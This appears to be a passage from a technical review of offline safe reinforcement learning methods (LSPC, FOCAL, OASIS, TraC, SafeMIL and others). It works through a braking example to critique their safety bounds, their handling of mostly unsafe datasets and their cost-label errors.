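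The first term makes the reconstruction accurate. The second keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so a random draw from it decodes to a plausible action. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The weights make the decoder learn mostly low-cost actions.

Koirala and colleagues derive two policies from this decoder. LSPC-S restricts each of the 32 numbers to between −0.25 and 0.25, picks a code at random and decodes it. LSPC-O trains another network to pick codes that decode to high-reward actions. It uses the same range, except on most Bullet Safety Gym tasks, where the range is ±0.6. The decoder stays frozen while this network trains, so the training can't overwrite what the decoder learned about cost.

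The search is safe only if every code in the permitted region decodes to a safe action. Weighting makes unsafe actions rare when codes are drawn at random, but the search selects codes for reward. If one code in 2,500 decodes to "continue" and continuing yields more reward, the search is biased toward that code. Koirala and colleagues acknowledge that LSPC-O can exploit inaccuracies in the decoder, sometimes with disproportionately high costs. In their tests on two tasks, LSPC-S stayed within the limit at inverse temperatures of 1, 2 and 4, but lower values raised the cost of LSPC-O and could make it unsafe. A safe result for LSPC-S, which draws codes at random, is therefore weak evidence that LSPC-O is safe.

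No theorem connects the width of the region to cost, and Koirala and colleagues leave that to future work. They chose the width using simulator runs, which aren't available to someone with only the log. The region is also an odd choice of "high-probability" set. A standard normal number falls within ±0.25 about 20% of the time, so the probability that all 32 numbers in a code do is about $3\times10^{-23}$. The region has the highest density, but if the codes follow the intended distribution, the decoder was trained on almost none from inside it. This matters less if the decoder ignores most of the 32 numbers, as often happens in autoencoders.

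In the paper's own tests on DSRL, LSPC-O kept average normalised costs within the limit, at 0.29 in MetaDrive, 0.27 in Safety Gymnasium and 0.20 in Bullet Safety Gym, and earned more reward than FISOR in all three. Some of the safety in MetaDrive came from a stricter rule that gives zero weight to steps with a predicted cost above 0.02. On the Walker2d task, LSPC-S, which is meant to be more cautious than LSPC-O, exceeded the limit with a cost of 1.28, while LSPC-O had a cost of 0.02.

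Keswani and colleagues retested LSPC-O with stricter limits and found average costs of 1.22 times the limit in MetaDrive and 1.29 times the limit in Safety Gymnasium. In MetaDrive, the stricter limits explain most of the change. Because LSPC doesn't use the limit in training, the original average of 0.29 across limits of 10, 20 and 40 corresponds to a cost of about 5 per run. The retest average of 1.22 corresponds to about 6 per run at a limit of 5. The stricter limits don't explain the change in CarButton1, where the same conversion gives about 4 per run in the original tests and 34 in the retest.

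### A bound of 2,828 on a cost of at most 100

Koirala and colleagues also prove a limit on how far LSPC-O can exceed $\kappa$. It rests on two assumptions about closeness:

- The final policy $\pi$ is close to the safe policy $\pi_s$ that the autoencoder represents: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_s)\le\varepsilon_1$.
- The safe policy is close to $\pi^*$, the best policy within the limit: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_s\,\|\,\pi^*)\le\varepsilon_2$.

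Then, if no single step costs more than $C_m$,

$$J_c(\pi)-\kappa\ \le\ \sqrt2\,C_m\,\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof compares $\pi$ with $\pi^*$, which is within the limit by definition. If $\pi$ chooses nearly the same actions as $\pi^*$, it visits nearly the same states and has nearly the same cost. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ accounts for the number of steps at which the two policies might differ, and the other accounts for the cost that can follow a single difference.

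With $\gamma=0.99$, $C_m=1$ and both divergences at 0.01, the bound is about 2,828. But the discounted cost of any policy is at most $1/(1-\gamma)=100$, even if it violates a rule at every step, so the bound is too loose to be informative. It drops to 100 only when both divergences are about 0.0000125. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 would require divergences of about $10^{-9}$. A tighter version of the argument halves the original bound to about 1,414, which is still far above 100.

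The second assumption causes a worse problem. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_s\,\|\,\pi^*)$ is infinite whenever $\pi_s$ sometimes takes an action that $\pi^*$ never takes. In the braking example, $\pi^*$ always brakes and a weighted policy continues on 0.04% of visits, so no finite $\varepsilon_2$ exists. This problem comes from using KL divergence to measure distance. An intermediate step of the proof uses total variation instead, which is 0.04% for these two policies. If the policies differed by that much in every state, that step would bound the excess at about 8 for unit costs.

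The bound also grows when a policy is safer than it needs to be. $\pi_s$ is chosen for the lowest cost, and $\pi^*$ for the highest reward within the cost limit. If the lowest-cost behaviour is to drive at walking pace, $\pi_s$ is far from $\pi^*$ and the bound is very large, even though the actual cost may be zero.

The formula doesn't include the cost critic. If the critic gives braking and continuing the same value, $\pi_s$ copies the log, the second assumption fails, and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem therefore assumes that the weighting worked. A researcher with only the log can estimate the first divergence at recorded states, because both policies are available as networks. Estimating the second divergence requires $\pi^*$, which is unknown.

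### Does more data close the gap?

According to an appendix to the same work, the excess shrinks towards zero roughly as $N^{-1/4}$, where $N$ is the number of samples. Halving the error would then take 16 times the data, compared with four times for PDOCRL.

One of the proof's two serious gaps is in how it moves from the states that $\pi^*$ visits to the states in the log. This step requires the ratio between the two frequencies, but the proof wrongly drops the ratio because its average is 1. Suppose a state accounts for 1% of the log but half of the visits of $\pi^*$, and the learned policy is always wrong there and always right elsewhere. Its average error is 1% over the log but 50% over the visits of $\pi^*$. The missing ratio is a form of the concentrability coefficient, so the theorem appears to avoid a coverage condition only because the proof omits the ratio.

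The other gap is that the theorem describes a learner that fits its policy directly to $\pi^*$ at the recorded states, which requires knowing $\pi^*$. LSPC instead fits its policy to recorded actions with weights from learned critics, and the theorem has no term for the critics' errors.

The theorem has one condition that anyone can check, which is that the log contains at least some safe data. Koirala and colleagues suggest that even one safe sample should be enough with unlimited training, but this is inconsistent with their own cap on the weights. If one record in 10,000 shows braking, the capped weight of 200 gives a policy that brakes on about 2% of visits, however long it trains.

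### Diffusion and flow models

An autoencoder is only one way to generate actions. FISOR uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from noisy copies of recorded actions and then produces an action by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in several steps. Tayal and colleagues use flow matching in EpiFlow. They mix a recorded action $a$ with random noise $\eta$ in varying proportions, $u_t=(1-t)\eta+ta$, and train a network $v$ to predict the direction from noise to action:

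$$\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v(s,u_t,t)-(a-\eta)\big\|^2 .$$

To generate an action, the program starts at a noise value and follows $v$ from $t=0$ to $t=1$.

These models can reproduce complicated mixtures of actions more faithfully than a simple autoencoder, but that helps only if the mixture is the right one. With the same critic and weights, a perfect diffusion model and a perfect autoencoder would both continue on 0.04% of visits at $\lambda=1$.

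Faithfulness matters most when the safe actions are far apart. Suppose half the drivers in a log steer left around an obstacle and half steer right. All three kinds of model usually turn noise into an action through a continuous function, so if some noise values produce "left" and others "right", some in between must produce "straight ahead", which no driver did. A good diffusion or flow model can make this band of noise values extremely narrow, and narrower than a blurrier model's, but it can't remove it.

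Diffusion is slower because it takes repeated steps to produce each action. Keswani and colleagues timed 1,000 steps of the Walker2d task, including the simulator, at about 18 seconds for FISOR and 1.43 seconds for their own autoencoder policy. At FISOR's rate of about 18 milliseconds per decision, a car travelling at 20 metres per second would move about 36 centimetres between decisions, which would rarely determine whether it crashes. The delay could matter on a slower onboard computer.

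### Following the critic's slope

Keswani and colleagues argue that exponential weights make training too sensitive to the critic. Their first result concerns how much the policy update would vary if someone trained the critic again with a different random seed. For normally distributed errors in the advantage ($V_c-Q_c$) with no bias and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the variance of the update, relative to the squared size of the correct update, is

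$$e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2}\big(e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2}-1\big).$$

With $\lambda=2$, this is 4.7 when $\sigma=0.5$ and about 2,900 when $\sigma=1$, so doubling the error multiplies the variance by more than 600.

Their method, FOCAL, has no exponential weights. It trains an autoencoder to reproduce recorded actions while pushing each reconstructed action $\hat a$ in the direction that a critic prefers:

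$$\|a-\hat a\|^2-k_r\,Q_r(s,\hat a)\quad\text{or}\quad\|a-\hat a\|^2+k_h\,Q_h(s,\hat a).$$

The left version applies in states that FOCAL estimates to be feasible, and it pushes the policy toward higher reward. The right version applies in all other states and pushes the policy toward a less severe worst violation. The constants $k_r$ and $k_h$ set the strength of the push. For this objective, Keswani and colleagues prove an upper bound on the update's variance. The bound grows linearly with the variance of the critic's error, so doubling the error quadruples the bound.

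The comparison is less one-sided than it seems. The exponential formula assumes uncapped weights, but practical methods cap them, which limits the variance but gives every action at the cap the same weight. FOCAL's bound also includes a factor for the network's sensitivity to its parameters, which could be large. Low variance doesn't make an update correct either, since a critic that wrongly rates "continue" as safe after every training run will consistently push the policy toward that unsafe action.

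In experiments on two tasks, replacing the slope with capped weights made the cost fluctuate more and exceed the limit at several points in training. The version with the slope stayed below the limit.

Following a slope also loses a useful property of weighting, which favours only actions that somebody took. Suppose the recorded action is "continue" and the slope pushes it towards braking. If the push is too weak, the car brakes gently at, say, 4 metres per second squared and needs 50 metres to stop when only 30 are available. The log may contain no gentle braking, in which case the critic's slope there is a guess. Keswani and colleagues bound how far the push can move the training target from the recorded action, but in feasible states their bound still allows a predicted violation at the target. They also state that the bound does not cover the actions the finished policy generates.

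FOCAL's selection of training steps can remove the safe actions in the braking example. It discards a step if the state looks infeasible but the recorded action looks safe, treating the two estimates as contradictory. They can be consistent, though, because FOCAL uses the same expectile setting as FISOR, which makes a state look infeasible whenever fewer than about 74% of its recorded actions are safe. If 10% of the drivers braked, FOCAL would discard the braking steps and train on the ones where drivers continued, relying on the slope to turn continuing into braking. Such discards made up less than 5% of the steps on the one task where Keswani and colleagues counted them.

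EpiFlow's final policy faces the same compromise between imitation and safety. Its flow model learns all recorded actions without weights, so on its own it would continue on 90% of visits. Tayal and colleagues then train a faster network that generates an action in one step and minimises

$$-\hat Q(s,z^*,a)+\alpha\,\|a-a_{\text{flow}}\|^2 ,$$

where $\hat Q$ is the combined value of safety and reward, $z^*$ is the highest reward target it rates as safe, and $a_{\text{flow}}$ is the flow model's action for the same noise. Only the first term steers away from unsafe actions. With a large $\alpha$, the policy imitates the drivers who crashed, and with a small one, it trusts $\hat Q$ far from the data.

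With this compromise, Tayal and colleagues report no violations on the eight Bullet Safety Gym tasks, over 500 runs for each of five training seeds. Small costs remained on other tasks, such as about 0.7 per run on CarButton1. They attribute these costs to sparse data near the boundary of the safe set, where errors can make $z^*$ slightly too high and the policy slightly too aggressive.

### Asking for a low cost

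A sequence model can work without a critic. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the recorded action from recent states and actions and from the reward and cost that the run went on to accumulate. To use the model, a user enters the total reward and cost they want, and after each step the program subtracts that step's reward and cost from those targets. The user can therefore change the cost limit without retraining.

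In the braking example, every driver who ended with zero cost had braked. A model conditioned on zero cost would therefore brake every time, although only 10% of the drivers did. It uses neither an inverse temperature nor a critic whose estimate of the danger could be wrong.

A generative policy can learn to copy runs that were safe only by luck. Suppose the obstacle is a deer that runs off half the time. Of every 100 drivers, 10 brake, 45 continue and avoid a crash because the deer runs off, and 45 continue and crash. Only 18% of the 55 drivers with zero cost braked. A model conditioned on zero cost would reproduce that share and crash on about 41% of its visits. An accurate cost critic averages over the deer's behaviour and would rate continuing as dangerous. Liu and colleagues assume in their analysis that a policy can reliably reproduce every recorded run, and they filter out runs with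 suspiciously good results. The filter works on rare flukes, but it would keep lucky runs that make up 45% of the data.

Users can also ask for the impossible. If the log contains no run with both a high reward and zero cost, the model has to extrapolate, and it may deliver the reward and ignore the cost. Liu and colleagues address this by adding copies of the best safe runs to the data, relabelled with impossible targets, so that the model learns to put cost first. They tested the parts separately on five Bullet Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 10:

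| Version | Average normalised cost | Average normalised reward (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.72 | 83.0 |
| Without relabelled runs | 1.54 | 85.0 |
| With one fixed action per input instead of sampling | 4.55 | 86.0 |
| Earlier transformer with only a cost target added | 4.42 | 86.4 |
| Cloning of safe runs only | 0.39 | 71.0 |

Adding a cost target is not enough to make the model meet it. Even the full method, when Keswani and colleagues retested it with stricter limits of 5 and 10, had average costs of 1.45 to 3.65 times the limit in the three simulators.

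### Discarding bad samples

A generative policy can propose several actions and use the critic to choose among them. FOCAL generates 16 candidates, keeps those with $Q_h\le 0$ and takes the one with the highest predicted reward. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the smallest predicted violation.

Filtering helps a great deal if the critic is exact. If each candidate has a 10% chance of braking, at least one of 16 brakes 81% of the time. But filtering can't select an action that the model doesn't generate. If each candidate has only a 1% chance of braking, at least one brakes only 15% of the time. On the other visits, the car continues because it has to take one of the generated actions.

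Filtering can't correct the critic's errors either. Suppose the critic wrongly passes one in ten "continue" candidates, with independent errors. If about 14 of 16 candidates continue, the critic passes at least one of them 77% of the time, and the policy picks it over braking because continuing has a higher expected reward. With 64 candidates, the figure is 99.8%. Real errors on similar actions tend to occur together, so adding candidates probably has a weaker effect.

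It didn't appear in FOCAL's tests on five tasks. On the simulated hopper, increasing the number of candidates from one to 16 reduced the normalised cost from 0.40 to zero and raised the reward from 0.50 to 0.83. On CarGoal1, however, filtering 16 candidates was not enough. The cost was between 1.36 and 1.63 for every fixed spread of the random codes, but fell to 0.80 when FOCAL narrowed the spread in states that looked close to danger. A narrower spread isn't always safer. On DroneRun, reducing it from 1 to 0.1 in all states raised the cost from 0.80 to 1.33.

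FOCAL's average cost was within the limit on all 26 tasks, but an average over training runs can be within the limit even when one of the policies is unsafe. On CarGoal2, the three runs had a mean cost of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.10, which is possible only if one of the three policies had a cost of about 1.9 times the limit.

Keswani and colleagues also checked how often the critic rated an action as safe before a violation. On the three tasks with violations, it did so at 12.5%, 22.1% and 25.7% of the steps that preceded one. Some of those actions may have been harmless, and a later action may have caused the violation. Either way, a "safe" rating did not mean that the policy would stay safe afterwards, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that FOCAL gives no guarantee for individual states. They measured these rates by running the finished policy in a simulator and could not have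 calculated them from the log alone.

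## What happens when most of the data is unsafe?

Most offline methods keep the policy close to the recorded actions. If most of those actions are unsafe, this pulls the policy towards unsafe behaviour. Lagrangian methods typically add a penalty $w\,L(\pi,\pi_\beta)$ to their objective, where $L$ measures the distance between the learned policy $\pi$ and the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$, and $w$ weights that distance.

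A common choice for $L$ is the squared difference between the policy's action and the recorded one. On average, this difference is smallest when the policy takes the average recorded action. Suppose 10% of the drivers 30 metres from the obstacle brake at 8 metres per second squared and the others don't brake at all. The average is 0.8, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second must brake at about 6.7 to stop in time. If 90% of the drivers had braked, the average would be 7.2, and copying it would stop the car. At this speed and distance, copying the average stops the car in time only if at least about 83% of the drivers brake.

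Lowering $w$ lets the policy differ more from the behaviour in the data. The policy then relies more on cost estimates for actions that few drivers took, which are the estimates most likely to be wrong.

### Tempting and conservative datasets

Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, call this problem safe dataset mismatch. They compare the policies behind a dataset with $\pi^*$, the best policy within the cost limit. A *tempting* policy has a higher expected reward than $\pi^*$. It must exceed the limit, since otherwise it would itself be the best permitted policy. A *conservative* policy has both a lower reward and a lower cost than $\pi^*$. Tempting datasets come from tempting policies, and conservative datasets from conservative ones. (A driver who is both slow and reckless may fit neither definition.)

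Nobody can apply these definitions exactly to a log, because they refer to the unknown $\pi^*$. Yao and colleagues therefore built three types of dataset from DSRL for their experiments. The tempting datasets have few safe runs, the conservative ones lack high-reward runs, and the *hybrid* ones have few runs with medium reward and medium cost. They plot the runs in each dataset but don't state what share is safe, so the results don't correspond to any particular percentage of safe runs.

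The main experiment used tempting datasets for six Bullet Safety Gym tasks, in which a ball, a car or a drone circles or runs along a track. Run tasks reward speed but penalise leaving the track or exceeding a speed limit. Yao and colleagues set a cost limit of 20 per episode and trained each method with three random seeds.

| Method | Tasks with average cost within the limit | Range of normalised costs | Average reward (share of the dataset's highest) |
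|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0 of 6 | 1.50 to 3.48 | 0.71 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0 of 6 | 1.96 to 5.19 | 0.78 |
| BEAR-Lag, a similar Lagrangian method | 0 of 6 | 2.84 to 8.44 | 0.65 |
| CDT | 1 of 6 | 0.67 to 7.56 | 0.63 |
| CPQ | 2 of 6 | 0.12 to 3.16 | 0.34 |
| COptiDICE | 2 of 6 | 0.12 to 3.87 | 0.64 |
| FISOR | 5 of 6 | 0.00 to 2.52 | 0.41 |
| BCQ-Lag on data from an autoencoder | 1 of 6 | 0.00 to 3.31 | 0.41 |
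| OASIS (BCQ-Lag on data from a diffusion model) | 6 of 6 | 0.02 to 0.89 | 0.55 |

Yao and colleagues attribute the failure of BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag to the constraint that keeps their policies close to the data. That can't be the whole explanation, because BCQ-Lag had a higher cost than plain imitation on four of the six tasks, even though it penalises cost and imitation doesn't. BCQ-Lag also optimises for reward, which in a tempting dataset usually comes with cost, and its penalty depends on a critic that may underestimate that cost.

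FISOR exceeded the limit only on DroneRun, but its reward was between 0.17 and 0.28 on three of the other tasks. Yao and colleagues attribute the low rewards to the shortage of safe, high-reward runs. FISOR's expectile may also contribute, because it makes states with mostly unsafe records look infeasible, and FISOR does not optimize reward in those states.

OASIS uses the same learner as BCQ-Lag, so the change from no safe tasks to six must come from the data. But OASIS earned a reward of only 0.13 on DroneRun, and on CarRun three other methods stayed within the limit and earned more reward. The costs on DroneRun (0.79 ± 0.54) and CarCircle (0.89 ± 0.59) also vary enough that at least one of the three policies must have exceeded the limit on each task.

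### Keeping only the safe runs

The simplest repair is to delete the unsafe runs and imitate the rest. In *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025) tested this on all 38 DSRL tasks, with three cost limits and three seeds per task. They used the standard datasets, which are also mostly unsafe overall, though less extreme than the tempting datasets. The last row of the table shows their own method, TraC, which also learns from the unsafe runs.

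| Training | Safety Gymnasium: reward, cost | Bullet Safety Gym: reward, cost | MetaDrive: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate all runs | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.42, 2.06 |
| Imitate safe runs only | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
| TraC | 0.40, 0.92 | 0.61, 0.52 | 0.53, 0.55 |

Filtering brought the average cost within the limit in all three simulators, although the filtered policies still exceeded it on several individual tasks. Filtering also reduced the reward, by more than half in MetaDrive.

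Filtering works when the remaining runs show how to do the task safely. It fails in the example of the robot that hits either hazard A or hazard B in every run. If every step must be safe, the filter deletes the whole log, including the evidence about how to avoid each hazard.

### Giving safe runs more weight

Reweighting keeps every run but makes the better ones count for more in training. If 10 runs out of 1,000 are safe, giving each of them a weight of 99 and the others a weight of 1 makes the safe runs half of the training signal. There are still only 10 safe runs to learn from, and an action that does not appear in the data has zero weight under any formula.

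Yao and colleagues found that reweighting worked on a dataset with broad coverage but not on a tempting one, and they blame the missing data. Their published formula complicates the comparison. It gives a run with total reward $R(\tau)$ and total cost $C(\tau)$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\big(\alpha_1R(\tau)^2+\alpha_2(C(\tau)-\kappa)^2\big),$$

with both constants set to 1. With a limit of 20, a run with a cost of 40 gets the same weight as an equally rewarding run with no cost. This may be a misprint, but if the experiment used the formula as written, the weights themselves could explain the failure on tempting data.

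*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a formula that does favour low costs:

$$W_\tau=e^{\alpha R(\tau)}\,\sigma\big(\beta(\kappa-C(\tau))\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which is near 1 when the cost is well under the limit and near 0 when it is well over. The constants have to suit the data. For example, with a limit of 20 and $\alpha=5$, setting $\beta=0.1$ gives an unsafe run with reward 1 and cost 30 4.5 times the weight of a safe run with reward 0.5 and cost 10. Setting $\beta=1$ instead gives the unsafe run about 1/1,800 of the safe run's weight.

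The same work has a theorem that helps to explain why CDT, which takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs, does badly on tempting data. Let $\alpha_F$ be the probability that a logged run from a given starting state has exactly the target reward and cost, $\varepsilon$ the probability that a step departs from deterministic behaviour, and $H$ the length of a run. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, the gap between target and result is at most of order

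$$\varepsilon\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha_F}+2\Big)H^2.$$

This example assumes runs of 200 steps, one random departure per million steps, and a value of 1 for the unstated constant. The gap is then at most 0.16 if half the runs match the target and at most about 4 if 1% do. A request for high reward and low cost is therefore least reliable when few runs in the data achieve both.

The theorem as printed limits only how far the cost can fall below its target, but safety requires a limit on how far the cost can rise above it. That upper limit probably holds too, because with fully deterministic transitions the ideal policy meets its reward and cost targets exactly. Anyone with the log can count the runs that come close to a target, but the count depends on how much rounding is acceptable, because exact matches almost never occur when rewards are continuous.

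### Generating the missing runs

OASIS adds data instead of reweighting the log. It trains a diffusion model on stretches of 32 states from the log, each labelled with its total reward and cost. It also trains three smaller models to predict the reward, the cost, and the action that leads from one state to the next.

To produce new data, the program starts from a recorded state, and the diffusion model generates a continuation in 20 denoising steps, given a chosen reward and a cost below the limit. The smaller models then fill in the actions, rewards and costs, and BCQ-Lag trains on the result. On BallCircle, a generated dataset less than 2% of the size of the original was enough to train a good policy. Training the generator took about four hours, and training the policy took another hour and a half.

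The generator can combine parts of different runs. In the example with two hazards, it could learn to steer around A from half the runs and around B from the other half, then produce the fully safe run that the log lacks. Yao and colleagues gave an autoencoder the same reward and cost targets, but it did much worse because it mostly reproduced the original runs regardless of the targets.

If no driver in the log ever braked, a generator can't learn from the log what braking does. The generator may also produce physically impossible runs. If a car starts 10 metres from an obstacle at 20 metres per second, every real continuation ends in a crash, because stopping in time would require braking at 20 metres per second squared and the car can manage only 8. The action model would still output an action, and the cost model could label the step as zero-cost. The policy would then train on data in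 which this state is wrongly shown as safe. Yao and colleagues don't describe a check for such cases.

The cost also depends on the number of denoising steps. With 10, 20 and 40 steps, the normalised cost was 0.72, 0.45 and 0.99 on BallCircle, and 0.16, 0.79 and 0.00 on BallRun. The rewards hardly changed. Yao and colleagues call the method robust to this setting, which describes the rewards better than the costs.

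### The OASIS bound

Yao and colleagues prove that a policy $\pi$ trained on generated data satisfies

$$J_c(\pi)-\kappa\ \le\ \frac{2C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\tilde O\big(\varepsilon_{\text{score}}\sqrt K\big)+C(d^*,L,K)+\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{inv}}}{2}}+\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{reg}}}{2}}\right),$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a single step, $K$ is the number of denoising steps and $d^*$ is the distribution of states that $\pi^*$ visits. The three errors come from the theorem's assumptions:

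- For some choice of target reward and cost, the generated states closely match those of $\pi^*$. The remaining error is $\varepsilon_{\text{score}}$.
- The actions that the action model fills in closely match those of $\pi^*$, with an error of $\varepsilon_{\text{inv}}$.
- The trained policy stays close to the generated actions, with an error of $\varepsilon_{\text{reg}}$.

The theorem therefore assumes that some setting of the generator reproduces the best safe policy. Given that assumption, we should expect a policy trained to imitate the generated data to be nearly safe. The theorem doesn't address the difficult question of whether a model trained mostly on unsafe runs can produce such data. In the log where everyone who met an obstacle drove into it, $\pi^*$ would stop in front of the obstacle and reach states that no recorded run contains. Even when a suitable setting exists, the theorem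 doesn't identify it. Someone with only the log can estimate $\varepsilon_{\text{reg}}$, but estimating the other two errors requires knowing $\pi^*$.

The term $C(d^*,L,K)$ is a problem even if all three errors are zero. Yao and colleagues call it a constant, but in their proof it includes $L\sqrt{K}$ times the square root of the number of state variables, where $L$ measures how sharply the distribution of states varies. For BallCircle, which has eight state variables, this part alone is about 12.6 with $K=20$, $L=1$ (the value for a standard normal distribution), and the unstated constant taken as 1. If $\gamma=0.99$ and the maximum step cost is 1, the theorem then allows an excess of about 2,500, although no policy can have a discounted cost above 100.

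The proof relies on an unproven claim that the states the learned policy visits lie between those in the data and those that $\pi^*$ visits. But a policy that averages drivers who steered left and drivers who steered right can go straight ahead, into states that neither group visited.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their method has difficulty achieving zero violations with imperfect demonstrations. In their experiment, better data brought average costs below a limit of 20 on six simulated tasks, which supports a weaker conclusion than the word "guarantee" in their analysis.

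### Using unsafe runs as negative examples

Unsafe runs can also teach a policy what to avoid. TraC, the method of Gong and colleagues, splits the log into desirable and undesirable runs. The desirable ones are the safe runs with the highest rewards. The undesirable ones are all the unsafe runs and, optionally, the safe runs with the lowest rewards. TraC first clones the whole log to get a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and then scores each run by

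$$\psi(\tau)=\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Ignoring discounting, a run's score is positive if the new policy is more likely than the clone to take the actions in that run. Training raises the score of desirable runs and lowers the score of undesirable ones. Training doesn't need a cost critic, so it avoids the errors one would introduce.

Because each label applies to a whole run, TraC also discourages the good actions in an unsafe run. Suppose two drivers follow the same road, and one brakes for an obstacle while the other hits it. Their shared actions are labeled desirable in one run and undesirable in the other, so the effects roughly cancel, leaving mainly the decision to brake. This works only if some safe runs pass through the same states as the unsafe ones, which anyone with the log can check. In the example with two hazards, every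 run is undesirable under an every-step rule, so TraC would discourage steering around hazard A as much as driving through it.

Gong and colleagues found that training on undesirable runs alone usually gave very low rewards, and on AntCircle it also gave a very high cost. Knowing that one action is bad doesn't identify a good one, particularly when actions are continuous and the alternatives are endless.

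They also tried leaving out the initial cloning of the log, which raised the average cost from 0.52 to 2.71 and lowered the average reward from 0.61 to 0.12 across the eight Bullet Safety Gym tasks. Removing the pull towards the data altogether is therefore not a remedy for unsafe data, because imitating the whole log, though unsafe, is still a much better starting point than none.

### Unsafe runs without cost labels

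All these repairs need recorded costs, at least a total for each run. Often a log has only a few runs marked unsafe, such as those in accident reports, and many more that nobody has checked. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) learns a cost function from 50 known unsafe runs and 200 unlabelled ones, without rewards or step costs.

SafeMIL compares groups of runs. It draws $K$ runs from the unsafe set and $K$ from the unlabelled set, and trains the cost function to give the unsafe group a higher average. If a share $p$ of the unlabelled runs is safe, the unlabelled group contains at least one safe run with probability

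$$1-(1-p)^K .$$

For $p=10\%$ and $K=64$, this is 99.9%. A theorem in the same work gives this as the probability that the unsafe group really has the higher average cost, assuming all unsafe runs have about the same cost.

That assumption matters most when safe runs are rare. Suppose 1% of the unlabelled runs are safe and have zero cost, while unsafe runs have an average cost of 100 with a standard deviation of 30. For groups of 128, the formula gives 72%. But the expected difference between the two groups' average costs is only 1, with a standard deviation of about 3.8, so the unsafe group has the higher average only about 60% of the time, which makes the training signal close to chance.

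After learning the cost function, SafeMIL imitates the unlabelled runs, giving more weight to those with low predicted costs. It was the safest of the methods without cost labels on three speed-limit tasks and on PointGoal1, but an older method was safer on PointCircle2. The results measure cost relative to COptiDICE trained with the true labels, not relative to a limit. Gong and colleagues measured COptiDICE's cost at 2.65 times the limit on average in Safety Gymnasium, where these tasks come from, so matching its cost doesn't make a policy safe.

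A later method, OSIL (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), trains a cost critic on the learned costs and adds the critic's predictions to the imitation objective. Its policies were about as safe as those of CDT trained with true labels. On PointCircle2, the policies gradually became less safe as the number of known unsafe runs was reduced from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, because fewer examples cover fewer kinds of danger.

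OSIL also depends on which unsafe runs it uses as negative examples. When those runs had low rewards as well as high costs, neither OSIL nor any competing method learned a safe policy on the two tasks tested. Most of the unlabelled runs had high rewards, and the negative examples contained little evidence about which of those were dangerous.

### Wrong cost labels

Labelling errors do more damage when most runs are unsafe. Suppose a sensor misses the violations in 5% of unsafe runs, and someone then keeps only the runs labelled safe. From a log of 1,000 runs, the result is:

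| Unsafe runs in the log | Truly safe runs kept | Unsafe runs kept by mistake | Unsafe share of the "safe" data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 900 | 100 | 45 | 31% |
| 990 | 10 | about 50 | 83% |

The sensor is equally reliable in every row, but in the bottom row, a policy that imitates the filtered data imitates mostly unsafe runs. Reweighting has the same weakness, since it would give extra weight to the mislabelled runs, and the most to tempting runs because of their high rewards.

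Burnwal and colleagues tested how labelling errors affect OSIL on PointCircle2 by replacing 10%, 20% or 50% of the known unsafe runs with runs from the unlabelled set. Safety worsened as the share rose, but with 20% replaced, OSIL still did better than the competing methods.

These errors are fairly mild. The known unsafe runs had an average cost of 248 and the unlabelled ones 130, so replacing 20% of the negative examples with unlabelled runs lowers their average to about 224, and replacing half lowers it to about 189. They remain clearly more dangerous than the rest. A systematic error could be worse. If a car's sensors never register side collisions, no negative example would show one, and more data from the same sensors wouldn't help.

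*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies the harder case in which an adversary changes a fraction of the data at will, and proves that offline learning is generally impossible unless the learner knows how large that fraction is. The result is not specific to cost labels, but a bound on the corrupted fraction has to come from outside the log, for example from an audit that compares a sample of the labels with video.

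## What happens when the unsafe data is removed?

The effect of removing unsafe data depends on whether whole runs or only the violating steps are deleted. Suppose that 70% of drivers brake 30 metres from the obstacle, while the other 30% continue and crash. Deleting every run with a violation leaves only the drivers who braked. Deleting only the violating steps removes the crashes but keeps the decisions that caused them, so a policy that imitates the remaining data still continues 30% of the time at that distance.

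### Staying where the data is

Deleting individual steps leaves a gap in the log that some learners can use to avoid unsafe states. The filtered log contains no actions for the car at full speed 10 metres from the obstacle, because every step from there ended in a crash. A *pessimistic* learner assumes the worst about anything missing from the log, so it gives this state a very low value. Continuing at full speed from 30 metres leads to this state, so that action gets a low value too. Braking leads to states where the log still contains actions, so the learner learns to brake even though the filtered log contains no crashes.

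Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found this preference when they trained standard offline algorithms on wrong rewards, which were zero at every step, random numbers, or the true reward with its sign reversed. In one dataset for the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it stayed upright for an average of 457 of 1,000 steps. A policy trained by imitation kept it upright for 541 steps, and ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, kept it upright for at least 997 with each of the three wrong rewards. Li and colleagues first had to delete the steps in which the robot fell. Otherwise a fall would have appeared in the data as a state that lasts forever, and a policy could have stayed within the data by falling over.

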